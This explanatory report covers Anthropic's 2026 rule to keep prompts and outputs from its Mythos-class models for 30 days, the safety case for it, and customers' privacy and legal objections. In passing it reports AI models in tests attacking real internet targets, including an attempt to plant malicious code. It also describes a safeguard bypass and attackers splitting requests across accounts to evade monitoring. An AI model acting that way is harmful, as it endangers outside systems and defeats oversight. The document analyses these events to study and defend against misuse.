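# Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule and the privacy objections of its business customers, 2026

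## The 30-day rule of June 2026 and what it replaced

Anthropic is an American company that develops AI models called Claude and sells access to them. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model. As a new condition of using the model, Anthropic would store every prompt (what a user or program sends to the model) and every output (what the model sends back) for 30 days, which it said was for safety. Most customers already had their data stored for about that long. The change affected business customers whose agreements, with Anthropic or with a cloud company reselling Claude, had previously ruled out such storage. Some of them objected on grounds of confidentiality, law and competition, and by September Anthropic had announced a replacement that lets customers hold the data themselves.

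### What a provider can store

A company that uses Claude sends its text to computers run by Anthropic or a cloud company. The text may be a question, a draft contract or a large part of the company's source code. The provider has to hold the prompt and the output in memory while the model works. Policy and contract mostly determine whether it also saves them to disk and how long it keeps them.

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets out its standard terms for businesses just before the rule. For businesses that used Claude through the API, the interface by which a customer's own software calls the model, Anthropic deleted prompts and outputs within 30 days. In products where staff go back to old conversations, it kept chats until someone deleted them, then cleared them from its back-end systems within 30 days. Anthropic also used misuse classifiers, automated systems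 that score prompts and outputs for signs of prohibited use. It could keep flagged text for up to two years and the scores for up to seven.

Zero data retention, or ZDR, was a negotiated exception to those terms. Two days before the rule, Anthropic's *API and data retention* defined it as an arrangement under which the company does not store customer data "at rest" (roughly, on disk) after returning the response, "except where needed to comply with law or combat misuse." Anthropic had to approve each arrangement and offered ZDR only to some enterprise customers.

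Zero data retention (ZDR) covered ordinary API calls and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, when a business used the tool under a suitable account. It did not cover the chat interface of Claude for Enterprise or API features that need storage to work. For instance, Anthropic kept batch jobs for 29 days and kept uploaded files until the customer deleted them. Even on calls that ZDR covered, Anthropic kept the misuse classifiers' results and could keep a flagged session for up to two years. The guarantee that the 30-day rule took away therefore applied only to a customer's ordinary, unflagged traffic.

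Many companies buy Claude through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry rather than directly from Anthropic, often because they already keep their data with that cloud company. On Bedrock and Google's platform, the cloud company was the data processor, meaning the party that handles data on the customer's behalf. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), prompts and outputs for every earlier Claude model on Bedrock stayed inside the systems of Amazon Web Services (AWS), and Anthropic never saw them. InfoQ credited that guarantee with getting Bedrock through customers' procurement and legal reviews. On Foundry, Anthropic ran the models and was itself the processor, according to Microsoft documentation cited by Meyer (2026) in *Clarification Need*, a question on a Microsoft forum.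 The new rule was therefore a bigger change for Bedrock customers than even for direct customers with ZDR, whose data already passed through Anthropic's systems.

### The new models and the text of the rule

"Mythos-class" is Anthropic's name for the tier of models above Opus, previously its strongest tier. Anthropic released the first, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies because it considered the model too dangerous to sell openly. A public version followed in less than three months, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly this happened.

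In June 2026, Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Fable 5, available to everyone, had misuse classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a rival model on Claude's outputs) to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and was available only to vetted partners. Anthropic reported in its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a diversion. In the other sessions, Fable customers in effect got the full Mythos model.

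Anthropic announced the retention rule near the end of the same post, and the rule took effect the same day. It would require 30-day retention "for all traffic on Mythos-class models", on its own services and on other companies' platforms. It promised not to train new Claude models on the data or use it for anything other than safety. Anthropic said the data would help it catch new kinds of attack, including attacks spread over many requests, and reduce the number of harmless requests that the classifiers block by mistake.

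Two help articles gave the details. Anthropic's *Covered Models* introduced the category to which the rule applies. Anthropic designates a model as a Covered Model because its abilities, for example in software engineering or cybersecurity, are well beyond those of earlier models and would make misuse more harmful. The article mentions capability thresholds but gives no figures for them, so customers had little to plan with except the company's statement that future models of similar ability would carry the same requirement. The first two Covered Models were Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic added version 5.1 of both on 31 August and version 5.2 of both on 9 November.

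The other article, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, covered access and deletion. Staff could read a conversation only if a system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. Anthropic automatically deleted the data after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it.

One of the two articles gives the retention period as 30 days, and the other as "at least 30 days". The difference is small, but it affects customers whom Anthropic described as unaffected. Under the standard API terms, 30 days had been the maximum and Anthropic could delete data sooner, but for Covered Models it became the minimum.

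Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, an analysis for corporate security teams, said that using a Mythos-class model voided any zero-retention term in a company's data processing agreement (the contract that governs what a supplier may do with a customer's data) for the traffic concerned, with no opt-out. That is a fair reading, but the rule applied only to traffic to the new models, so a company could keep its agreement intact by staying with Opus 4.8 and going without the better model.

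### Who had to change

The table sets out the position of each kind of customer immediately before the rule and under it.

| Customer | Before 9 June 2026 | Using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer plans (Free, Pro, Max) | Anthropic keeps chats until the user deletes them, then clears its back-end systems within 30 days | No change |
| Claude for Enterprise, chat interface | Anthropic keeps chats until the customer deletes them or a period set by the customer runs out | No change |
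| API, standard terms | Anthropic deletes within 30 days | Anthropic keeps data for at least 30 days |
| API or Claude Code with ZDR | Anthropic stores nothing after the response, apart from the exceptions for law and misuse | 30-day storage |
| Amazon Bedrock | Data stays inside AWS and Anthropic does not see it | 30-day storage, with the customer's consent to sharing with Anthropic at launch |
| Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry with ZDR | No storage under the ZDR arrangement | 30-day storage |
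| Any customer using only older Claude models | Existing terms | No change |

The rule changed the least for consumers. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, those who let the company train on their chats had already agreed to have them stored in de-identified form for up to five years. Enterprise customers could set their own retention period for chats, but Anthropic did not allow less than 30 days, so they already had the same minimum.

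Anthropic would not offer ZDR in any workspace (a division of a company's Claude account with its own settings) where users could reach a Covered Model. A company that enabled Fable 5 in a workspace therefore lost ZDR for the older models there too. To avoid this, a company could put Fable 5 in a separate workspace. Foundry customers needed a separate subscription to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. For companies running Claude Code with ZDR through Claude Enterprise, the ZDR setting applied to the whole organisation, and Anthropic offered to help them set up a second, experimental organisation.

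Bedrock customers got contradictory accounts of where their data would go. Anthropic's help article, as it stood on 10 June, said that retained data "stays in your AWS environment." AWS's launch announcement said that customers had to turn on a setting called "provider_data_share" before using Fable 5, and that their data would then leave AWS's "data and security boundary." AWS's account deserves more weight for the launch period because it described the setting customers had to turn on. InfoQ's report agreed with AWS's account and added that the setting went live in the same minute as the models, with no advance notice to security teams.

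AWS later changed the arrangement. By 23 November, under the terms in its *Data retention*, AWS kept Fable prompts and outputs in its own systems for up to 30 days, and its own staff did the human review that Anthropic requires. AWS now calls the old setting "legacy" and states that it does not share content with model providers "today". That wording leaves open whether any customer's data went to Anthropic over the summer. Bedrock also treats each model separately, so AWS keeps nothing from Opus 4.8 even in an account that permits retention for Fable. Google Cloud likewise stores prompts and responses for up to 30 days, in the region the customer has chosen, but it still requires customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to enable sharing with Anthropic.

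### Withdrawal, return and replacement

Three days after the rule took effect, the US government ordered Anthropic, for an unrelated reason, to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. It arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic cut off access for all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

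A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new misuse classifier, which by its own figures blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, with the cloud platforms to follow. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) described the result as a fragile truce.

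The episode did not soften the 30-day rule, which Anthropic defended in its statement of 12 June. The company argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards), so it had to be able to detect and study the successful ones. It listed 30-day retention as part of its defence against jailbreaks, while conceding that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers." After the three days in June, InfoQ advised Bedrock customers who had turned on data sharing for a whole account to turn it off again, since the model they had done it for was gone. When Fable 5 returned, Lutkus (2026), in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, warned readers in those professions that the rule still applied.

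The main dates in 2026 are these:

- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the 30-day rule takes effect.
- 12 June: Anthropic withdraws both models from all customers after the US government's order.
- 1 July: Fable 5 returns with the rule unchanged.
- Late July: The Wall Street Journal reports on a Silicon Valley backlash against Anthropic, with the rule as part of the story.
- 20 August: Sholto Douglas of Anthropic appears to confirm reports of a system that leaves the data with customers, according to The Stack.
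- 1 September: Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 and announces new safeguards for enterprises, which Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) covered the same day.
- Late November: the new arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), opens in public beta.

Thirty-day retention is still the default for all six models listed in the 24 November version of Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Press coverage in September tended to treat the rule as finished, as in CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, whose title overstates what happened. Anthropic had added alternatives for some customers. EFS lets a company keep the monitoring data in cloud storage it controls, and until EFS is ready for them, eligible companies may use Fable with ZDR for their own internal applications. Anthropic decides who is eligible and may withdraw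 the permission. In late November, the June terms still applied to ZDR customers that had neither this permission nor EFS.

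## Anthropic's case: some misuse shows only across many requests

Anthropic's case for the 30-day rule starts with how capable the new models are. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 shares its underlying model, so anyone who defeats Fable's safeguards gets much the same ability. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one challenge 122 times on several models, with the normal safeguards off and internet access on. In ten runs a model acted against real targets on the internet, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the risk report Anthropic published on 14 August. The most serious action was an attempt to plant malicious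 code in an open-source project.

Anthropic admitted in June that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, and its own testing fits that. Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would let a user work with Fable as if it had no safeguards, and found none. But the UK institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic aimed to make any remaining universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could "detect and prevent them before they are used at scale." This plan relies on detection as well as prevention, and a provider that deletes everything immediately loses much of its ability to detect misuse.

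Some misuse would also get past a perfect filter, because no single request in it is objectionable. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters in August. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security engineer might ask either question in the course of ordinary work. OpenAI was promoting a rival product for its zero retention, so it had a commercial reason to deny that a provider needs to look across requests, but it accepted the point and disputed only whether the provider has to see the text.

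Anthropic argues that it has reason to monitor even a bank or law firm that objects it is not a criminal, because a customer's credentials can be stolen. An API key works like a password for software, and whoever steals one can send requests that appear to come from its owner. According to ai.rud.is's summary of the risk report, Anthropic has seen intruders use a customer's account or key to attack that customer's own systems, employees or clients, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. A thief using a respectable customer's ZDR account would therefore be very hard to detect. This is probably the best part of Anthropic's case, since it gives customers who object to the rule a reason to want it.

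*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the September post that announced the replacement, contains Anthropic's fullest statement of its general claim. Anthropic argued that because sophisticated misuse can be spread across many tasks, sessions and accounts, a provider has to store data "for a meaningful period of time" and compare interactions, and cannot analyse each one separately and then discard it. In a passage of the August risk report that Axios quoted, the company still called the rule "essential" despite the disadvantage with customers that it had conceded in June, and added that the risk to its business would be greater if competitors did not follow. Anthropic presumably believes its argument, since it accepted that disadvantage, but it could still be wrong.

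### The cases Anthropic has disclosed

When it introduced the rule, Anthropic said that state-sponsored espionage and data extortion campaigns show up only across many requests. It also noted that someone trying to get past a model's safeguards may make many attempts before one works. Three months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provided the fullest evidence, covering operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

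In one espionage case, a Russian-speaking operator, whom Anthropic links to a known state hacking group, used Claude at every stage of a campaign against more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The operator also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. In another case, a Chinese-speaking group targeted about 50 organisations. It saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions so that Claude could resume the campaign each time with the accumulated context. Someone who saw only one session would have seen only a small part of the campaign.

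The extortion cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. They also extracted data belonging to about 200 customers of another company, which sells software to businesses. They stole AI keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

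A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys. The activist's software rotated between keys so that its traffic blended in with the legitimate owners' traffic, and the activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets. In another case, an attacker used the same few techniques, and a victim's stolen keys, against about thirty AI companies in four days.

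Two less dramatic cases illustrate the argument better. A buyer in Moscow used Claude to get round European export controls through price requests, tender documents and supplier searches that Anthropic calls "individually mundane". A Chinese app studio advertised its dating service as fully human but ran more than 4,700 AI personas on its apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, and no single one revealed the deception or the scheme for charging users.

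Distillation accounts for the largest numbers of exchanges. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

Some misuse does run across many requests, and some of it is serious. It is less clear whether these cases support the June rule. Nearly all of them took place on Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, the weaker models to which the rule does not apply. The only misuse of a Fable or Mythos model that Anthropic found was one distillation case. Anthropic therefore caught these operations under the old terms, although a list of the ones it caught cannot show how many it missed. Many of the culprits also used fake or resold accounts, whose traffic Anthropic probably stored anyway.

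In May 2026 Anthropic investigated a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company does not sell it. It used a ZDR service to hide what its users were sending. One user wanted help with a grant application for research that would make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and the scientists kept using Claude through partners with ZDR.

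Both sides could cite this case. It began when a misuse classifier blocked a single request, and that kind of safeguard works without stored text. But much of what Anthropic then learned seems to have come from accounts that the platform's developers held outside the ZDR channel. Anthropic could not go back and read what the scientists had sent through that channel.

### A worked example

Arithmetic can partly show how much a longer record helps. Suppose, using illustrative figures that are not Anthropic's, that a misuse classifier flags 1% of innocent requests and 5% of malicious ones, and that 1 account in 10,000 is malicious. A million accounts would then include 100 malicious ones and 999,900 innocent ones.

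If every account sends one request, the classifier marks about 5 malicious requests and about 10,000 innocent ones, so only about 1 in 2,000 marked requests comes from a malicious account. A provider could not ban anyone on that basis, and staff who read the marked requests would spend nearly all their time on innocent people.

Now suppose every account sends 200 requests and the provider, using the same classifier, counts each account's marks. An innocent account gets 2 on average and a malicious one gets 10. About 55% of malicious accounts get 10 or more, but only about 1 innocent account in 25,000 does. That makes about 55 malicious accounts and 40 innocent ones, so an account with 10 or more marks is slightly more likely than not to be malicious. A single mark multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 9,999 by 5, whereas 10 or more marks in 200 requests multiply them by roughly 13,600 (0.55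 divided by 0.00004).

The calculation is too generous because it assumes that marks are independent, meaning that one mark on an innocent account does not make another more likely. Firms that test their clients' computer security will repeatedly set off a cybersecurity classifier. Suppose 1,000 of the innocent accounts belong to such firms and the classifier marks their requests as often as it marks malicious ones. About 545 of them would reach 10 marks, and the malicious share would fall from over half to about 1 in 12.

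| What the provider acts on, among a million accounts | Malicious accounts found | Innocent accounts found | Chance that an account found is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark on one request | 5 | About 10,000 | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 10 or more marks in 200 requests, marks independent | About 55 | About 40 | A little over one half |
| The same, with 1,000 innocent accounts that attract marks as often as malicious ones | About 55 | About 585 | About 1 in 12 |

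An attacker can also divide the 200 requests among 20 accounts. Each account then sends 10 requests and gets half a mark on average, so no account comes near the threshold. In that case, counting marks helps only if the provider can work out that the accounts are connected.

### Stored scores and stored text

In the basic example, the provider needs a score for each request and a way to tell which account sent it, but it doesn't need to store what the customer wrote. Anthropic could already keep scores and flagged sessions for years, even under ZDR, so it has to show why it also needs the unflagged text that the June rule added. In its public explanations, Anthropic tends to skip this step and go straight from the need to compare requests to the need to keep prompts and outputs. There are reasons for needing the text, and some of Anthropic's own experience supports them.

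The best argument for keeping the text is that a score reflects only what the classifier could recognise on the day. If investigators discover a new kind of attack in October and want to know who was using it in September, the September scores will not help much, because the classifier was not set up to detect it. With the text, they can run a new classifier over the old traffic.

Anthropic has had to do something like this. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that from May 2025 to April 2026 the company failed to run its biological-weapons classifiers on traffic from contractors who help train its models. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of their flags, so a policy of storing only classifier scores would not have helped for those eleven months. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic ran a newer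 model over the transcripts it had retained. Excluding authorised testing, it flagged 62 transcripts and found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

A search for biological research is an example closer to the rule itself. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harm as well as good. Anyone using scores alone probably could not tell the two apart.

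Stored text helps reveal misuse only if someone searches it, though. In July Anthropic went back through 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and found three in which Claude had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. The security company Sophos gave Anthropic credit for finding this in its own transcripts. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that Anthropic had the transcripts all along and noticed nothing until events at OpenAI prompted a review. The transcripts made the discovery possible, but Anthropic had them for months before it found the break-ins. These were Anthropic's own tests, so they show little about how closely it watches customers' traffic, but they do suggest that storing text is easier than finding problems in it.

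Text also helps to link accounts. Thousands of accounts that send the same unusual instructions probably have one owner, and a score would not reveal that. In the Alibaba case, the operators added a fixed prompt to each request. In several influence operations, people reused files of instructions almost word for word over hundreds of sessions. There are other ways to link accounts, however. Anthropic identifies networks of fake accounts partly from metadata (information about a request other than its content) and from signs of irregular activity. A provider could also store a fingerprint of each prompt, a short code calculated from the text, so that identical prompts have identical codes. That would catch exact copies but miss instructions that an attacker reworded each time. The text is better evidence than these substitutes, but how much better depends on how careful the attackers are.

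The last use is clearing false alarms. In the third row of the table, more than nine in ten of the accounts the provider finds are innocent. A security firm and a burglar get the same scores, so someone has to look at what the account was doing. Anthropic argues in its September post that a human reviewer still adds value by confirming real misuse and dismissing false positives. Anthropic could already keep flagged sessions, so the rule gives the reviewer only the unflagged traffic around them. That traffic may contain the innocent explanation, such as a contract in which the client agrees to the test.

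False alarms also matter to people who never come under review, since each one diverts a Fable user to the weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic changed its biology classifiers in August and cut these diversions by about 85% in its own tests. Such improvements require many innocent requests that the classifiers wrongly stopped, and Anthropic gets these from its consumer and standard business customers. Hospitals and banks with ZDR may send unusual requests that other customers do not, but this seems a weak reason to override their agreements.

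Of these uses, only re-examining old traffic really depends on keeping unflagged text, because providers have partial substitutes for the others. Storage length also matters most for this use.

### Why 30 days

Anthropic says that its safeguards for these models need "a retained window of usage data", but does not explain why the window is 30 days rather than 7 or 90. When the company revised its help article in the autumn, as *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it repeated the examples from June and still gave no reason for the length.

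A longer window helps against an attacker who works slowly. Suppose a malicious account in the worked example spreads its 200 requests evenly over four weeks. A provider that can look back only one week sees 50 of them at a time. To be about as confident as before, it has to wait for 7 marks among those 50, and only about 1% of malicious accounts will reach that number in a given week. With all four weeks of records, it finds 55% of them. In the disclosed cases, ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks and the activist's campaign on stolen keys lasted a month, so a week of records would have covered only part of either.

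But this is an argument for keeping scores for a month, and Anthropic could already keep them for years. How long the text needs to be kept depends on how long after an event someone thinks to look for it. In the two reviews of old transcripts, that delay was much longer than 30 days. The earliest of the three break-ins happened in April, and Anthropic reported them on 30 July. The gap in the biology classifiers began eleven months before it ended. If Anthropic had deleted those transcripts on the schedule it promises its customers, much of the evidence would have been gone before anyone looked. These cases suggest that 30 days is rather short for the purpose that best justifies keeping text at all.

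A 90-day rule would have covered more, but it would have tripled the amount of confidential text in storage at any time, and customers who objected to 30 days would hardly have accepted it. A seven-day rule would have been easier on them but too short to examine a slow attack. It might have been enough for a fast one, such as a disclosed breach that went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A safety investigation suspends deletion, so Anthropic has 30 days to notice a problem but can take longer to investigate it.

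The most likely explanation for the 30-day period is administrative. Anthropic already deleted ordinary API traffic within 30 days, so its systems and contracts were built around that limit, and the rule brought the exceptions into line with it. That is a sensible reason for a company in a hurry, but it is unrelated to how long attacks last.

### What the published figures leave out

Anthropic has published several numbers about its safeguards, but apparently none measures how much the stored text adds to them. The 85% cut in biology diversions and the launch figure for diverted sessions both concern how classifiers treat requests as they arrive. The success rate of the classifier trained in June concerns a single technique.

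Anthropic's counts of banned accounts do not give a detection rate either. The company studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it had found through a mix of automated safeguards and human investigation. When it announced the study, Anthropic explained that it included only cases with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so the 832 are a subset of all the accounts it banned. Such a count measures the misuse a company found, while a detection rate would also require an estimate of the misuse it missed.

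It is also unclear how often investigators got their first lead from the stored record. *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic's page on how its investigators work, lists detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources, but not how many cases came from each. At least one of the September cases, a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, began with a tip from outside researchers.

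The risk report states that Anthropic caught "several" attacks through hijacked accounts only by looking across many requests. This is the closest thing to a direct measure, and it is useful evidence that the method works. It does not show whether scores would have been enough, how many customers' accounts Anthropic had to examine, or whether any of the victims had ZDR.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes the related complaint that neither company has disclosed the specific criteria it uses to judge whether something is a cyberattack or unsafe. There is a decent reason to withhold the criteria, since attackers would read them too. But Anthropic could publish how many campaigns it has caught using text that no classifier had flagged, and how many innocent accounts its staff reviewed to find them, without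 telling attackers anything useful.

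## The confidentiality objection: companies may not be free to share this data

A company is often not free to share the text in its prompts, even if storing that text helps catch misuse. The text may concern patients, clients, account holders or other businesses, and the company has legal or contractual duties to them. Security, legal and compliance specialists raised this objection within days of the launch.

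### What an agent sends

In a chat window, the user decides what to send to the model. An agent is software that lets the model carry out a task by opening files and running commands, so the model largely determines what it reads. Suppose a developer asks an agent why an invoice is wrong. The agent searches the source code, reads a log and perhaps queries a database, and whatever it finds becomes part of the next prompt. The model has no memory between calls, so the agent normally resends the earlier material each time. A ten-word question can lead to a prompt as long as a book, containing customers' names from the log and a password from a configuration file.

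Forrester warned that coding agents inherit a developer's access to sensitive data, cloud credentials, source code and office tools. Office agents can have similar access to email, contracts and design files. *Fable 5's Double Exposure* (Willing, 2026) points out that staff at a company like Microsoft routinely work with confidential product plans, unreleased financial figures and customer information. AWS advertised Fable 5 for finance and legal work, and for reading charts and tables inside PDFs, so its intended uses include work with confidential documents.

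Telling staff not to paste in client records works fairly well for chat, but much less well for an agent that can run for days and open files nobody mentioned. Forrester advises companies to run coding agents in sandboxes with as little access as possible. That helps, but much of the work agents do for a client requires access to the client's files.

Under zero retention, the provider still received this material but usually kept nothing afterwards that an intruder could steal, a court could demand or a reviewer could read. Some legal duties apply as soon as a supplier handles the data, whether or not it stores anything. The 30-day rule changed less for those duties than its critics suggested.

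### Whether the rule overrode existing agreements

Anthropic made giving up zero data retention (ZDR) a condition of using Fable 5. On Anthropic's own API, a request to a Covered Model from a workspace with ZDR returns an error. Bedrock also blocks the request if the customer's setting is zero retention, according to AWS's documentation of 16 June. The customer therefore had to change a setting before any prompt reached Fable 5. Read literally, Forrester's statement that the rule "overrides existing zero-retention agreements" would mean that Anthropic had started storing data it had promised not to store, which is not how the systems worked.

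Forrester was nearly right that there was "no opt-out." In the same documentation, AWS told customers who needed both zero retention and a model that requires storage to contact their account manager. AWS and the model's provider would then consider each account individually. AWS gave no criteria for approval, and Anthropic was telling customers that the rule applied on every platform, so a compliance officer could hardly have counted on an exception.

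The opt-in also gave less protection than it might seem, because someone who wasn't responsible for the data could change the setting. In Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock*, the security researcher Chris Farris explained that anyone with a suitable key could change it for a whole AWS account with one command. AWS included the command in its launch announcement, but according to Farris it had not yet published its instructions for blocking the change across a company. AWS also logged the change under a different source from ordinary Bedrock activity, so many companies' monitoring tools would have missed it.

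Once someone had changed the setting, it could easily stay changed. *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock*, published by the Japanese firm Classmethod, reports that one of the firm's engineers checked an account on 1 September and found that it had permitted sharing since launch day, twelve weeks earlier. The setting did not affect older Claude models in the account.

### Where Bedrock customers' data went

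A hospital or bank that had approved AWS as a supplier had not necessarily approved Anthropic, so it needed to know which company would hold its data. At launch, AWS told customers that the data would leave its boundary, while Anthropic told them that it would stay. Anthropic's wording, which The Context's *Mythos Has a Hidden Price* (2026) noted on 11 June, was still on its help page on 26 July. AWS also contradicted itself on launch day, telling customers in a shorter notice that Bedrock "keeps your data within AWS infrastructure" (AWS, 2026). This was probably its standard description of the service.

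The contract is better evidence than any of these. ConductAtlas (2026), which records changes to companies' terms, has the version of AWS's service terms dated 9 June. A new clause required users of certain Anthropic models to consent to the transfer of their content and its metadata to Anthropic for abuse detection. By consenting, the customer instructed AWS to make the transfer, and Anthropic would process the data under its own data processing agreement. A week later, AWS's documentation also described Fable prompts and outputs as "shared with Anthropic".

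Farris suggested that both companies could be right if the data stays in AWS storage and Anthropic's classifiers and approved reviewers access it there. This would explain Anthropic's wording, but it fits poorly with a contract that provides for a transfer. It would also make little difference to a company that must not disclose a record to Anthropic, since Anthropic's staff could read the record either way.

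AWS switched to keeping and reviewing the data itself on 1 September. The transfer clause was still in the 20 August terms, but ConductAtlas shows that AWS removed it from the 1 September version. AWS released Fable 5.1 the same day, and HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, which reproduces AWS's announcement, confirms that the new model does not require sharing data with Anthropic.

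AWS's launch announcement correctly described the terms from 9 June to 31 August, when customers could use Fable 5 on Bedrock only by agreeing that Anthropic could receive their data. The model was withdrawn in June, so customers could use it for only about two months of that period. Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called via Bedrock* (2026) dates its return to Bedrock to between 1 and 5 July, with the sharing setting still compulsory. Anthropic's description has been correct since 1 September. None of these documents shows whether AWS ever sent Anthropic any data.

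Anthropic says that data retained through Google Cloud stays there, although Google requires Fable 5 customers to enable sharing with Anthropic. AWS also sells a separate product called Claude Platform on AWS. Under terms recorded by ConductAtlas, Anthropic processes that product's data outside AWS, in a location it chooses. A company that has approved "Claude on AWS" should check which product it bought.

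### What the duties require

Most of the duties that critics cited allow 30-day storage under certain conditions, some of which are expensive to meet. Few forbid it outright.

| Duty | Effect on 30-day storage | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: data minimisation | Conditional | A good argument that storing all the text is necessary |
| GDPR: storage limitation | Conditional, and probably met for unflagged text | A definite deletion date |
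| GDPR: rules on processors | Conditional and costly | Authorisation, new contract terms and updated records |
| US health privacy | Conditional, but forbidden for patient data outside a suitable agreement | An agreement that covers the exact product and settings |
| Lawyers' confidentiality and privilege | Conditional | Reasonable precautions, and sometimes the client's consent |
| Bank rules on non-public information | Mostly costly, with stricter limits on some material | Checks on the supplier and limits on how it uses the data |
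| Promises to the company's own customers | Forbidden if the contract rules it out | The customer's agreement |

#### European data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies when prompts contain information about identifiable people. A company has to limit that information to what it needs for its purpose (data minimisation) and delete it when it is no longer needed for that purpose (storage limitation). The law sets no general maximum number of days for keeping it.

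Data minimisation is the harder test for Anthropic. If classifier scores and flagged sessions would catch nearly as much misuse, it is hard to argue that keeping the rest of the text is necessary. Critics can point to Bedrock, where AWS keeps only flagged traffic for most OpenAI models but all traffic for Fable 5 and 5.1, according to the early November version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. A regulator might accept Anthropic's case for looking across many requests, since preventing crime is a legitimate purpose. But it would probably want better evidence than Anthropic has published of what the unflagged text adds.

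The storage limitation principle is easier to satisfy, because thirty days is a definite limit and companies often keep security logs for longer. Anthropic's two-year limit for flagged text is harder to defend, but it already applied under zero data retention (ZDR).

The GDPR also distinguishes a processor, such as AWS on Bedrock, from the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data. A processor needs the controller's authorisation before it brings in another company, known as a sub-processor. InfoQ and Farris both concluded that Anthropic had become a sub-processor for Bedrock customers. Those customers would therefore have to amend contracts, update their supplier lists and records of processing, and reconsider the legal basis for each use, which would mostly require time and lawyers' fees.

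A more difficult problem is that Anthropic wants the text for its own purpose. A supplier that decides for itself why to keep personal data may count as a controller, and its customer then needs a legal basis for giving it the data. AWS's clause dealt with part of this by having the customer instruct AWS to make the transfer, but a developer's command does not supply a legal basis. If Anthropic received the data in the United States, the customer also needed valid grounds for sending it abroad, even if it had chosen a European data centre such as the one in Stockholm, where AWS offered Fable 5 from launch.

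Farris also raised the CLOUD Act, under which US authorities can compel American companies to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. This objection is weaker for Bedrock customers because AWS is also an American company. The main change is that retention creates stored data that could be handed over. Forrester also noted that the 30-day window matches a period in a White House executive order on sharing new models with the government. But Forrester describes the order as concerning early access to models, so the match is poor evidence that the government will see customers' prompts.

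#### Patient records

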